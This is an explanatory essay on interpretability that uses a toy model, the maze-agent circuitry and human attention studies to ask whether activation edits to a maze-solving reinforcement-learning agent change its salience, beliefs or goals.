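# Telling a salience edit from a goal edit: tests across objects, tasks and locations

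## Editing an agent's activations, and what the edit might change

Researchers can change how a trained neural network behaves without retraining it. While the network runs, they overwrite some of its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and the rest of the computation uses the new values. This is called an activation edit. The edit doesn't change the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, so its effect stops when the researcher stops applying it.

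In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made such an edit to a simulated mouse that runs through mazes to find cheese. They set one of the 32,768 activations at one layer of the mouse's network to a high value, and the mouse often walked to the place in the maze corresponding to that activation, although there was no cheese there.

It is hard to say what the edit changed. The mouse may have come to want that spot, or to believe the cheese was there. Or the spot may only have stood out and drawn the mouse, as a flickering screen draws the eye. The mouse would have taken the same walk in each case, so we can't tell from the walk which of these happened.

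### The maze agent

A policy network controls the mouse. This is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. The observation is a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the whole maze, and the actions are up, down, left, right and staying put. At each step, the program draws an action from these probabilities, moves the mouse, and feeds the network a new picture. The network has no memory, so it must form any belief about the cheese afresh from each picture, and a researcher who wants an edit to last for a whole walk must apply it at every step.

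Most of the network consists of convolutional layers, each with a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a certain colour or edge in one part of the image also responds to it in other parts. The output of one filter is a channel, and the grid of values that a channel takes across the image is its feature map.

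In a toy example, each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and a filter computes red + green − 2 × blue − 1 for each pixel, replacing negative results with 0. Pure yellow (red 1, green 1, blue 0) gives 1, while pure red, pure green, white and black all give 0. In a black-and-white maze with one yellow piece of cheese, the feature map is therefore 0 everywhere except at the cheese. If we then write a 5 into another cell of the map, the picture and the weights stay the same, but the later layers receive a grid as if there were a very strong patch of yellow there. Those layers might use the 5 as the position of the cheese, as a place to process more heavily, or as a place to go.

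The real network is much deeper, with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. The grids shrink as the picture passes through the layers. Mini and colleagues edited a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels, each with a 16 by 16 feature map, giving the 32,768 activations. The maze is a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with smaller mazes padded out by walls. One cell of a feature map therefore covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction, and the researchers convert between the two grids by scaling.

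Mini and colleagues used maze agents that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained fifteen networks for 200 million steps each on 100,000 generated mazes, varying only where the cheese could be. It was always in the top-right square for the first network, anywhere in the top-right 2 by 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5 by 5 agent.

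Researchers confined the cheese to provoke goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. The idea came from Evan Hubinger, and researchers still use the set-up. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a rebuilt version called "cheese in the corner". An agent that had only ever found cheese in the top-right square ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the corner. The 5 by 5 agent is less consistent. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge.

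The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic may not reveal the agent's goal, because it isn't used to choose actions. In CoinRun, another game in the same study, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different stand-ins for the intended goal.

### Belief, salience and goal

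Suppose a shopper who came in for milk is now walking down aisle nine. If a clerk told her that the milk had moved there, her belief has changed, but she is still after milk. If a pile of tins under a flashing light caught her attention and she drifted towards it, although she has no use for tins, the change is in salience. If she remembered that she is out of rice, which is in aisle nine, she has a new goal.

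The same distinctions apply to edits. A belief edit changes what the agent represents as true, such as where the cheese is. A salience edit changes how strongly a location or feature influences the agent's processing, regardless of how much the agent values it. A goal edit changes how much the agent values a specific target, wherever that target is. For a network as small as the mouse's, "belief" can just mean an internal state that varies with the cheese's position and that the rest of the network uses as that position.

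The definition of a goal edit depends mainly on the words "wherever that target is". Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as states that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world to direct behaviour, and they point to an old test with rats. Experimenters let a rat learn where the water is in a maze, then move the water. A rat that soon stops going to the old place shows evidence of a goal, while one that keeps going there looks more like it is acting from habit.

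Langosco and colleagues use a definition that rests on behaviour alone. They compare two kinds of explanation for the path τ that an agent takes: that it was pursuing some reward function R, or that it was a mere device following a fixed rule. If the first makes the observed paths more probable on average, the agent counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule then shows which goal it appears to have:

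P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

This serves their purpose of separating an agent that competently pursues the wrong thing from one that merely fails, but it helps less with an edited agent. When the mouse walks to the edited spot, the formula shifts probability towards reward functions that give reward there. A mouse that wrongly believed the cheese was there would take the same path, and the calculation would count its error as a new desire, because it lets the reward function R vary but holds the agent's beliefs about the world fixed.

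Salience can belong to a place or to a feature. A patch of the screen might attract the mouse whatever is in it, or yellow might attract the mouse wherever it appears. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same preference in a simplified 5 by 5 maze without dead ends. Attraction to a fixed place can't explain this, because the objects' positions varied. The preference is consistent with yellow having become either salient to the agent or its goal.

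In vision science, salience has a narrower meaning. *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), a glossary that 21 researchers with rival views wrote together, ties a stimulus's salience to its contrast with its surroundings, so a red berry stands out among leaves but not among other red berries. *Stimulus Saliency Modulates Pre-Attentive Processing Speed in Human Visual Cortex* describes a saliency map that combines such contrasts in colour, orientation and motion at each point of the visual field, and attention goes to the point with the highest total. Itti and Koch wrote well-known computer models of such maps. But when people search for something, their aims also raise some points of the map above others. Fecteau and Munoz therefore argued that a map combining contrast with current aims should be called a priority map, a proposal that *On the link between attentional search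 and the oculomotor system* takes up.

A priority map is ambiguous in the same way as the edited mouse. A high number at one point on the map may come from contrast or from relevance to the task, and we can't tell which from the number alone. It may even reflect an object's worth. *Learning attentional templates for value-based decision-making* found that activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex of monkeys tracked the value of the objects on display and did not represent their colour, even though colour determined that value.

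The way things look on the screen may matter to the mouse even when nobody edits it. Mini and colleagues used three distances in each maze to predict whether the agent would end up at the cheese, and were right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork in the route to the cheese, which still helped with the prediction after they accounted for the number of steps along the path. An agent that considered only path length would have no use for straight-line distance, because walls make it useless for judging how long a walk will take. The researchers concluded that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of it. This suggests that salience affects the unedited agent, but an edit could still work in another way.

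### Motivation or belief

Mini and colleagues raised an activation in channel 55, one of eleven channels whose active spot follows the cheese around the maze. They tend to describe the network in terms of goals, writing of "goal representations" and of steering the network through its "internal motivational API", as if it had controls for its wants.

When the team first posted its results online, earlier in 2023, a reader questioned this wording in a comment. The reader asked why channel 55 should be treated as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese when it could simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the cheese, that belief should change, and channel 55 does change.

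Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, answered that several channels, including 42 and 88, carry the position of the cheese, and that each seems to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. He suggested thinking of each channel as a perceptual gate to its own version of cheese-seeking. This counts against a single central record of where the cheese is, but not against belief as such, since several routines could each use their own copy of the same information.

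Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, instead counted changing where the agent thinks the cheese is as one way of retargeting its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to some region of the maze, where the region follows the cheese if there is any. On this definition, editing channel 55 edits the motivation, because the channel helps determine the region. He expected people to find this odd at first. Motivation must ultimately consist of parts that are not themselves motivational, and anyone who looks at one of those parts alone will be tempted to say that it only represents where something is.

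The reader accepted that much but objected that editing beliefs will not give scalable control. Once an agent is clever enough and its plans are complicated enough, the reader argued, no dependable rule links a change in its model of the world to a kind of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. The reader would reserve the word "values" for any part of an agent that does allow that sort of control. A utility function is the textbook case, though the reader granted that agents trained by reinforcement learning might have nothing of the kind. Turner agreed about belief edits. He said he was mainly interested in how learned motivation is built, and did not think it practical to control a very advanced AI by retargeting it from the inside.

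Part of this disagreement is about words. Turner's definition counts an edit to the agent's belief about the cheese's location as an edit to its motivation, so no experiment on channel 55 could show that the edit was one and not the other. But the reader's objection is empirical, because it concerns what an edited agent will do in situations that nobody tried when making the edit. The discussion hardly mentioned salience, although Grietzer's perceptual gates are a close idea.

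Later work has not made it easier to choose between these readings. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up study of an agent with several targets, describes redirecting the agent by adding the same amount to every cell of a channel. This edit doesn't single out a location, so it is hard to interpret as giving the agent a false location for the cheese, but it could change either how much the agent values a kind of target or how salient that kind of target is.

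The answer matters because the three kinds of edit lead to different behaviour once circumstances change. Suppose the shopper in aisle nine learns that the milk is in aisle two. If a false belief about the milk sent her to aisle nine, she turns round, but if she came for rice, she stays. If the shop moves the rice to aisle four and tells her, she will follow it only if she wants rice. A shopper who stopped for the flashing light will go wherever the light is moved, whatever is on the shelf below. When a researcher plants a false location and mistakes it for a new goal, the agent still has its old goal, which will direct its behaviour again once the false location no longer does.

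A shopper with a false belief would also discover her mistake on reaching the shelf, but the mouse cannot, because it has no memory of having looked and the edit is reapplied at every step. To find out which kind of change they have made, researchers have to vary the circumstances themselves, by putting a different object at the edited place, changing the task, or moving the edit.

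## What a salience edit, a belief edit and a goal edit each predict

A toy model with invented numbers can show what each kind of edit should do when the object, the task or the location changes. It leaves out almost everything about how the mouse's network works. In the model, an agent gives every location x a score U(x):

U(x) = a(x) + g(x) × Σ p(o at x) × w(o)

The sum runs over the kinds of object o that the agent knows. The belief p(o at x) is the probability the agent assigns to such an object being at x, and w(o) is the object's worth in the agent's current task. The sum is therefore the worth, positive or negative, that the agent expects at x. The gain g(x) multiplies this expected worth, and the fixed pull a(x) adds the same amount to the score no matter what is at x.

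Suppose that cheese is worth 2, a key 0 and a hazard −2. Before any edit, a is 0 and g is 1 everywhere, so each location scores the worth of whatever is in it, and an empty location scores 0. To choose between locations x and y, the agent uses softmax, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities:

P(x) = exp(U(x)) / (exp(U(x)) + exp(U(y)))

The choice depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the choice is 50:50. From there, an edit that raises the score of x by 1.5 shifts the choice to about 82:18 in favor of x, and one that raises it by 2 shifts the choice to 88:12.

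A belief edit changes p, a goal edit changes w, and a salience edit may change either a or g. A change in a, called additive salience, draws the agent to a location equally strongly whatever is there. A change in g makes good things attract more and bad things repel more.

The table below shows how each of four edits changes the score of one location. The additive edit sets a to 1.5 at that location, and the gain edit sets g to 2. The belief edit makes the agent certain that the location contains cheese, in addition to anything really there. The goal edit raises the worth of keys from 0 to 2, wherever they are.

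| Edit | Nothing there | Key | Cheese | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive salience | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Gain | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Belief | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Goal (keys) | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the two salience edits, only the additive one draws the agent toward all objects alike. The other changes the gain, and doubling the gain changes a hazard's value from −2 to −4, so the agent avoids the hazard more.

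But the additive row looks much like the belief row, especially if the belief edit leaves some doubt. An agent that is 75% sure of cheese at the location adds 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to its score, as the additive edit does. The two edits then have the same effect when a key or a hazard is at the location, and differ only when real cheese is there, because the belief edit adds nothing if the agent already sees the cheese.

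Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the maze to reduce variance when they mapped how well their edits could steer the mouse to each square. Their maps therefore cover only the "nothing there" column, where additive salience and a false belief about cheese predict almost the same thing.

### Changing the task

Next, the agent gets one task in which cheese is worth nothing and another in which it is worth −2 points. The other objects keep their values.

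| Edit, and what is at the location | Cheese worth +2 | Cheese worth 0 | Cheese worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive salience, anything | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Gain, cheese | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Gain, hazard | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Belief, anything but cheese | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Goal (keys), key | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The belief edit's effect vanishes when cheese is worthless and reverses when cheese is penalised, because the agent then avoids a place where it wrongly expects cheese. The additive pull stays at 1.5 in both cases. Changing the task therefore separates the two edits, which changing the object could barely do.

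Varying the task isn't enough to separate all the edits. Gain at a location with cheese produces the same three numbers as a false belief at a location without any, so a researcher also has to vary the object. The goal edit is as steady across tasks as the additive pull, so to separate those two, the researcher has to move the key. The goal edit's effect moves with the key, while the additive pull stays at the edited location until the researcher moves the edit.

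These predictions assume that w follows the task and isn't a fixed liking, and experiments on people give some support for that. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) showed 31 hungry people pairs of snacks and asked them to pick the one they would rather eat in some trials and the one they would rather avoid in others. They looked longer at the better snack in the first task and at the worse snack in the second. If attention simply amplified how much people like things, it should have favoured the better snack in both tasks. A separate group of 32 compared circles of dots, and looked longer at the fuller circle when asked for the most dots and at the emptier one when asked for the fewest. A gain edit should likewise amplify whatever the current task makes important.

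### Additive pull or gain

Researchers who study human choice have argued for years over whether looking at something adds a fixed amount to its appeal or multiplies its value. The attentional drift-diffusion model takes the second view. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which ends in a choice when it reaches a bound. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, give its equations. While a person looks at the left item, each moment moves the total towards "left" by

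d × (r_left − θ × r_right)

plus noise. Here r is an item's value, d sets the speed, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the item that the person isn't looking at. If θ is 0.5 and both items are worth 1, looking left pushes the total towards the left item by 0.5d. If both are worth −1, it pushes the total away by the same amount. People should therefore favour what they look at when the options are good and reject it when they are bad, as the gain row of the first table also implies.

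Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008), in *Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention*, found this reversal. They alternated pictures of two foods, showing one for 300 milliseconds at a time and the other for 900. The longer display made people more likely to choose a food they liked and about 7 percentage points less likely to choose one they disliked, such as Spam or baby food.

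*Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices* (Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel, 2026) found no such reversal. Participants chose between two lotteries in which they could only win money, or two in which they could only lose it, and could look back and forth for as long as they liked. They favoured the lottery they had looked at longer, about as strongly for losses as for gains. Eum and colleagues suspect that showing the options one at a time, as in the food experiment, encourages people to judge each option separately and so produces the reversal.

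A multiplier could also explain their result, which looks like an additive pull. If people measure value from the worst outcome on offer, even a loss counts as slightly positive, and the multiplier makes it more attractive. Response times favoured this explanation, because people chose between two losing lotteries faster when both were relatively mild, which a purely additive pull doesn't predict. When Eum and colleagues fitted a model with both mechanisms, the additive part was about as large as the value signal for lotteries drawn as coloured dots, but roughly ten times weaker for lotteries given as numbers.

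The toy model has the same weakness. If worth is measured from the hazard, a hazard is worth 0, a key or an empty location 2, and cheese 4. Doubling the gain then adds 0, 2 and 4, so nothing repels the agent more than before. A researcher can't infer which zero point the agent uses from its unedited choices, because softmax depends only on differences in worth, and adding 2 to every location doesn't change them. A researcher who sees an edited agent drawn to an empty location, or no more wary of a hazard than before, therefore can't yet rule out a change in gain.

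Shifting the zero point does not change the slope of the effect against an object's value. Gain has a larger effect on more valuable objects, while an additive pull has the same effect on all of them. *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison* likewise predicts, from the attentional model, that gaze will sway choices more when the options are valuable. Testing several objects of graded value is therefore better than testing just one good and one bad.

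Zylberberg and colleagues looked for this slope in four sets of food-choice data. People tend to choose the item they looked at last, and under the multiplicative model this tendency should grow with the combined value of the two snacks. It didn't grow in any of the four datasets, and in some it shrank. They suggest that people's eyes often move to an item after they have already decided on it, though they grant that this doesn't fully explain why people choose what they look at longer. The dispute over people remains open, and *Monkeys exhibit human-like gaze biases in economic decisions* describes the direct comparisons of the two mechanisms as not fully conclusive. When researchers edit activations, the choice can't have caused the edit, because they make the edit before the agent chooses.

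A gain on attention also need not be a gain on value. Krüger and Scharlau (2021), in *The time course of salience*, use an equation from a theory of visual attention that has almost the same form as the second term of the toy model:

attentional weight of x = κ(x) × Σ η(x, j) × π(j)

Here κ is the salience of the stimulus x, η(x, j) is the evidence that x belongs to category j, and π(j) is how relevant that category is to the task. These weights divide a limited processing capacity, so they can't be negative. A hazard with a high weight gets more processing, but whether the agent then avoids it more depends on how later stages use the result.

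An additive effect on behaviour also doesn't show that the network is adding anything. In *Differing effects of attention in single-units and populations*, Hara, Pestilli and Gardner (2014) simulated a population of visual neurons, using human brain scans to set a key parameter. Attention multiplied the response of neurons well matched to the stimulus. In poorly matched neurons, it acted more like an increase in the stimulus's contrast. Averaged over the whole population, these effects looked like a constant added at every contrast. An average over many channels or mazes could hide a multiplier in the same way, so looking at individual mazes would help too. The toy model's a and g describe how an edit affects choices, but not how the layers produce that effect.

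### Edits that the tests can confuse

An agent may want to reach a place rather than an object. In the toy model, this goal would add a constant to that place's score whatever was there, as *a* does. Changing the object or what cheese is worth therefore can't distinguish this goal from *a*.

This problem arises in practice with the mouse, because training seems to have given it a goal of this kind. Mini and colleagues computed a "top-right vector" from the difference in activations between two versions of a maze, one with a higher top-right corner. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. It is hard to tell whether the vector strengthened a goal of reaching the corner or just made the corner more prominent.

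Changing the size of the maze would help a little, because it moves the corner to a different point on the screen. An agent whose goal is the corner should go to the corner's new position, while an agent pulled towards a fixed point on the screen should still head for that point. If the agent's goal is the fixed point itself, the two predictions are the same again.

An edit can also make a feature salient instead of a place. Suppose the keys are yellow and an edit adds 1.5 to the score of anything yellow. The agent will go for the keys wherever they are in the maze, as it would after a goal edit. To tell the two edits apart, a researcher can offer a grey key and a yellow hazard. An agent that goes for the grey key has a goal involving keys, while one that goes for the yellow hazard is responding to the colour, although the colour could itself be its goal.

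Ceiling effects can hide real differences. If x contains cheese and y is empty, the unedited agent already chooses x 88% of the time. The additive edit raises this to 97% and the gain edit to 98%, and distinguishing the two would take a great many trials. This is a problem because we need real cheese to tell an additive pull from a belief edit. When Mini and colleagues added the cheese vector (the activations with cheese in the maze minus those without), the mouse became no more likely to seek cheese, and a ceiling effect is one possible reason.

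A researcher can avoid much of this by putting something of equal worth at y, with cheese against cheese, a hazard against a hazard, and nothing against a key. The unedited choice is then 50:50. With cheese at both locations, the additive edit gives 82%, the gain edit 88% and the belief edit 50%. With hazards at both, the additive edit gives 82%, the gain edit 12% and the belief edit 88%.

### The crossed design and its scores

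The full test covers every combination of four contents for a location (nothing, a key, cheese or a hazard), three tasks and two places to apply the edit, for a total of 24. The researcher runs each combination with the edit, with a random edit of equal size, and with no edit.

The unedited agent is the baseline and also shows whether the test is fair. It should ignore keys, avoid hazards and stop seeking cheese when cheese loses its value. If it keeps seeking penalised cheese, it hasn't registered the new task, so the effect of a belief edit won't reverse either.

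The random edit shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all, but it can be too harsh. When the maze researchers added random numbers about as large as those in the cheese vector, the mouse's behaviour became partly incoherent, and almost any orderly edit looks selective by comparison. A useful extra control is to write an equally high value into a channel that doesn't track the cheese's location.

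For each combination, the researcher can measure the effect as a change in log-odds:

E = ln(P(x) / P(y)) with the edit − ln(P(x) / P(y)) without it

Here x is the edited location. Going from 50:50 to 82:18 gives an E of about 1.5, so E recovers the changes in the two tables for the toy model with matched locations. The random edit has its own E for comparison. Four simple scores then summarise the results.

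| Score | Additive salience | Gain | Belief | Goal (keys) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull: E at an empty location when cheese is worthless | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value: E at cheese minus E at a hazard, usual task | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Task: E at an empty location when cheese is rewarded, minus E there when it is penalised | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Target: E at a key minus E at an empty location, usual task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

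A goal of reaching a place would affect the pull score, so that score needs a further check with resized mazes. A boost to the colour of the keys would affect the target score, which needs a further check with recoloured objects. The value score requires testing hazards as well as cheese, so the agent must have learned to avoid something.

Real edits may do several things at once. If an edit adds a pull of 1.5 and also plants a belief in cheese, the scores still separate the two effects, with a pull score of 1.5 and a task score of 4. A gain and a false belief are harder to separate. If an edit doubles the gain and makes the agent certain of cheese, the score of a location with real cheese rises from 2 to 4. The score of a location with a hazard rises from −2 to 0, because the imagined cheese cancels the hazard and doubling zero gives zero. Both changes are +2, so the value score is 0 and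 doesn't reveal the gain. The task score doubles to 8, but a researcher who didn't know what cheese was worth to the agent could attribute that to a belief edit alone. Researchers should therefore publish the effect in every combination as well as the scores.

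## Setting one point of a maze agent's feature map

In the toy model, an additive pull raises a location's score by the same amount wherever the location is. We can check this in the maze agent, because Mini and colleagues aimed edits at every open square of 100 mazes and measured how well the edits steered the mouse to each one. The edits worked much better in some places than in others. To see why, we have to follow an edit through the network.

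### From the picture to an action

The network has three blocks of five convolutional layers. Each block halves the grid's width and height by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the 64 by 64 picture shrinks to 32 by 32, then 16 by 16, then 8 by 8. The researchers edited the network partway through the second block, after eight of the 15 convolutional layers.

At that point, channel 55 is normally about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere. To steer the mouse to a maze square, the researchers multiply the square's coordinates by 16/25 and set the corresponding cell of channel 55 to +5.5. A square 20 across and 15 up gives 12.8 and 9.6, roughly the cell 13 across and 10 up. A maze 13 squares wide covers only about eight cells in each direction, so neighbouring squares sometimes share a cell and edits aimed at them are identical.

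The rest of the network then runs as usual. The next layers replace negative inputs with 0, so the 5.5 passes through them, while the −0.2 values pass only along a shortcut that skips those layers. The researchers also set every other cell of channel 55 to exactly −0.2, which erased the real cheese's signal in that channel. This edit steered the mouse about as well as the original one, and the mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese. The small negative values therefore seem to matter little.

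Seven convolutional layers follow the edit. Their filters are 3 by 3, so each layer can spread the edit's influence by one cell in every direction. Three layers work on the 16 by 16 grid and four on the 8 by 8 grid, where each cell is twice as wide, so the influence can spread about eleven cells on the original grid. An edit near the middle can therefore affect the whole grid.

Finally, the network flattens the grid into one long row that lists every cell of every channel. The next layer has a separate weight for each entry, and the last layer turns the result into probabilities for 15 outputs. There are more outputs than the mouse's five actions because Langosco and colleagues used the same design for several games. Seven outputs make the mouse stay put, three move it left, three move it right, one moves it up and one moves it down.

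### Why the active spot follows the cheese

Because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, its response to the cheese moves when the cheese does. This property is translation equivariance. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, describe it as the output shifting by as much as the object. If T shifts a picture x and f is a convolution, then

f(T(x)) = T(f(x))

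Equivariance holds only roughly in the maze agent. One cell at the edited layer corresponds to a width of four pixels in the picture, and a maze square is about 2.6 pixels wide, so moving the cheese by one square doesn't move the active spot by a whole number of cells. The walls around the cheese also change when it moves. But equivariance still explains why the spot in channel 55 follows the cheese to places where the agent never found cheese in training.

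A cell's value depends only on part of the picture, called its receptive field. This field grows with each layer, and faster when the network shrinks the grid. The maze researchers calculated that a pixel in the corner of the picture can affect only 25 of the 256 cells of a channel at the edited layer, while a pixel in the middle can affect 100. A cell near the middle can therefore depend on about two-fifths of the picture.

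A cell in the feature map doesn't depend equally on every pixel in its receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible influence on a cell, measured by how much the cell's value changes when a pixel changes slightly. For example, if each layer adds up three neighbouring values in a single row, five pixels influence a cell after two layers, with weights 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. After three layers, seven pixels do, with weights 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1, because seven routes connect the middle pixel to the cell and only one connects each outermost pixel.

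With more layers, these weights approach a bell curve. The full receptive field widens in proportion to the number of layers n, but the curve widens only in proportion to √n. After eight such layers, the full field is 17 pixels wide, while the curve's standard deviation is about 2.3 pixels.

Real networks have uneven weights and nonlinear steps, but Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in them. In a network they trained to label street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, and the effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after. If the maze agent is similar, a high value in channel 55 mostly reflects what is near the corresponding place in the picture. Training widened the effective field, so a researcher would have to measure it in the trained maze agent to know how local channel 55 is.

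### How the network can still tell places apart

If every layer treated all places alike, an edit's effect could depend on the surroundings but not on the place itself. Two features of the network let it depend on the place too. One is padding. A 3 by 3 filter centred on the edge of the grid extends one cell beyond it, and networks usually fill these missing cells with zeros. Suppose a row contains only ones, and a filter adds up three neighbours. Counting from the edge, the first layer gives 2, 3, 3, 3 and the second gives 5, 8, 9, 9. After two layers, the two cells nearest the edge differ from the rest, and each further layer spreads this difference further inward.

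Kayhan and van Gemert showed that even one layer can use the edges of a picture to detect location. They put the same image patch in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a picture and trained a network with a single 5 by 5 filter to classify the pictures by corner. The network kept only the largest value of the filter's output, which should have discarded the location, but it classified the pictures perfectly. A filter can do this by placing its response slightly to one side of the patch, so that the response falls outside the grid near one edge but remains inside it near the opposite edge.

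They then surrounded the pictures with black borders to test how far from the edge this works. ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, could still tell the corners apart with a 128-pixel border. A network with a receptive field only 33 pixels wide failed when the patch was far from the edge. Every point in the mouse's 64-pixel picture is within 32 pixels of an edge.

Networks also learn this information through ordinary training. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of networks trained to classify photographs and trained a small extra layer to predict each point's horizontal position from their activations. Predictions from the activations of VGG16, one of these networks, had a correlation of 0.74 with the true positions, compared with 0.01 when the extra layer had only the picture. The correlation rose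 from 0.10 for the earliest of VGG16's five blocks to 0.66 for the deepest.

Removing padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. This drop may exaggerate the role of padding, because Islam and colleagues kept the weights that the network had learned with padding, and removing it may have disrupted other things too. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues concluded that networks can't encode position at all without padding. But Kayhan and van Gemert calculated that unpadded convolution is the type most able to exploit location, because the filter covers cells near the edge fewer times than cells in the middle. The disagreement matters little for the mouse, whose filters must use padding because its grids shrink only where the network halves them.

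The other feature is the flattened layer. Because it has a separate weight for every cell, it can learn that activity in the top-right cell favours going up, while the same activity in the bottom-left cell favours no direction. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) describes two versions of a network with the same basic design as the mouse's, for 96 by 96 pictures. One version has 13,824 values after flattening. The other first averages each channel over the whole grid, which leaves only 96 values and discards where in the grid the activity was.

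*Impoola* (2025) tests this kind of averaging on games from Procgen, the collection that includes the maze. It measures how much an agent's action probabilities change when the picture shifts, and attributes part of the benefit of averaging to agents becoming less sensitive to these shifts. Averaging over quarters of the grid, which preserves some information about location, left the agent more sensitive than averaging over the whole grid. Someone could train a maze agent with averaging and repeat the edit. If the edit's effect then varied less from place to place, the flattened layer would be a likely cause of the variation in the original agent.

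### Finding and testing the eleven channels

Peli Grietzer found channel 55 by looking through the channels that changed most when the researchers removed the cheese from the picture. When he set the whole channel to 0, the mouse sought the cheese slightly less and otherwise behaved as before. The team then searched all 128 channels for ones whose active spot visibly followed the cheese, and picked eleven: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

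Picking channels by eye can miss information that is spread over many channels. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the same agent independently but did not repeat the edit. In the first layer, they found no single channel that responded specifically to the cheese, but the cheese stood out when they compared pixels across all 64 channels. The same method revealed little at the layer with channel 55, where one clustering algorithm put many cells into one group and left the others in groups of their own.

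Mini and colleagues tested the eleven channels by resampling. They ran the network on a second maze, recorded the channels' activations, and copied them into the network while it ran on the first maze. If the channels affect the mouse's behavior only by encoding the cheese's location, copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change that behavior, however different the walls are. Copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there.

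They tried this in 200 mazes, at the fork where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. The mouse's most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Even a perfect set of cheese channels wouldn't change the action every time, because the new location may lie in the same direction from the fork, or be somewhere the mouse wouldn't go even for real cheese. But the 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information that affects behaviour.

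A broader measure gave weaker results. For the first 30 mazes, the researchers calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over all open squares. They compared the cheese-tracking channels with eleven others chosen at random.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
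| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place, which should have changed almost nothing, changed behaviour more for these channels (0.88%) than for the others (0.60%). The researchers suspect that they had picked channels with an unusually strong effect on behaviour in general. They compared channel 55 with a randomly chosen channel, 52. Channel 52 changed the probabilities by 0.06% wherever the cheese was, while channel 55 changed them by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere.

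The percentages in the table are small partly because they are averaged over maze squares. Most squares are in corridors, where the mouse has only one sensible way to go, whatever its network encodes about the cheese. The effect was much larger at forks.

Resampling also has an advantage over writing in +5.5, because it copies only values that the network itself produces. The mouse's behaviour at the forks therefore shows that ordinary activity in these channels can redirect it. This is consistent with both a false belief about the cheese and a pull towards wherever the channels are active.

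### How well the edit steers the mouse

To compare targets at different distances, Mini and colleagues calculate a normalised path probability. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. If this path takes t steps, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the mouse takes the correct action aᵢ at square sᵢ, the score is

P_path = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

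The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. If the mouse takes each correct step with probability 0.9, it completes a 10-step path without a mistake 35% of the time and a 20-step path 12% of the time, but the score is 0.9 for both.

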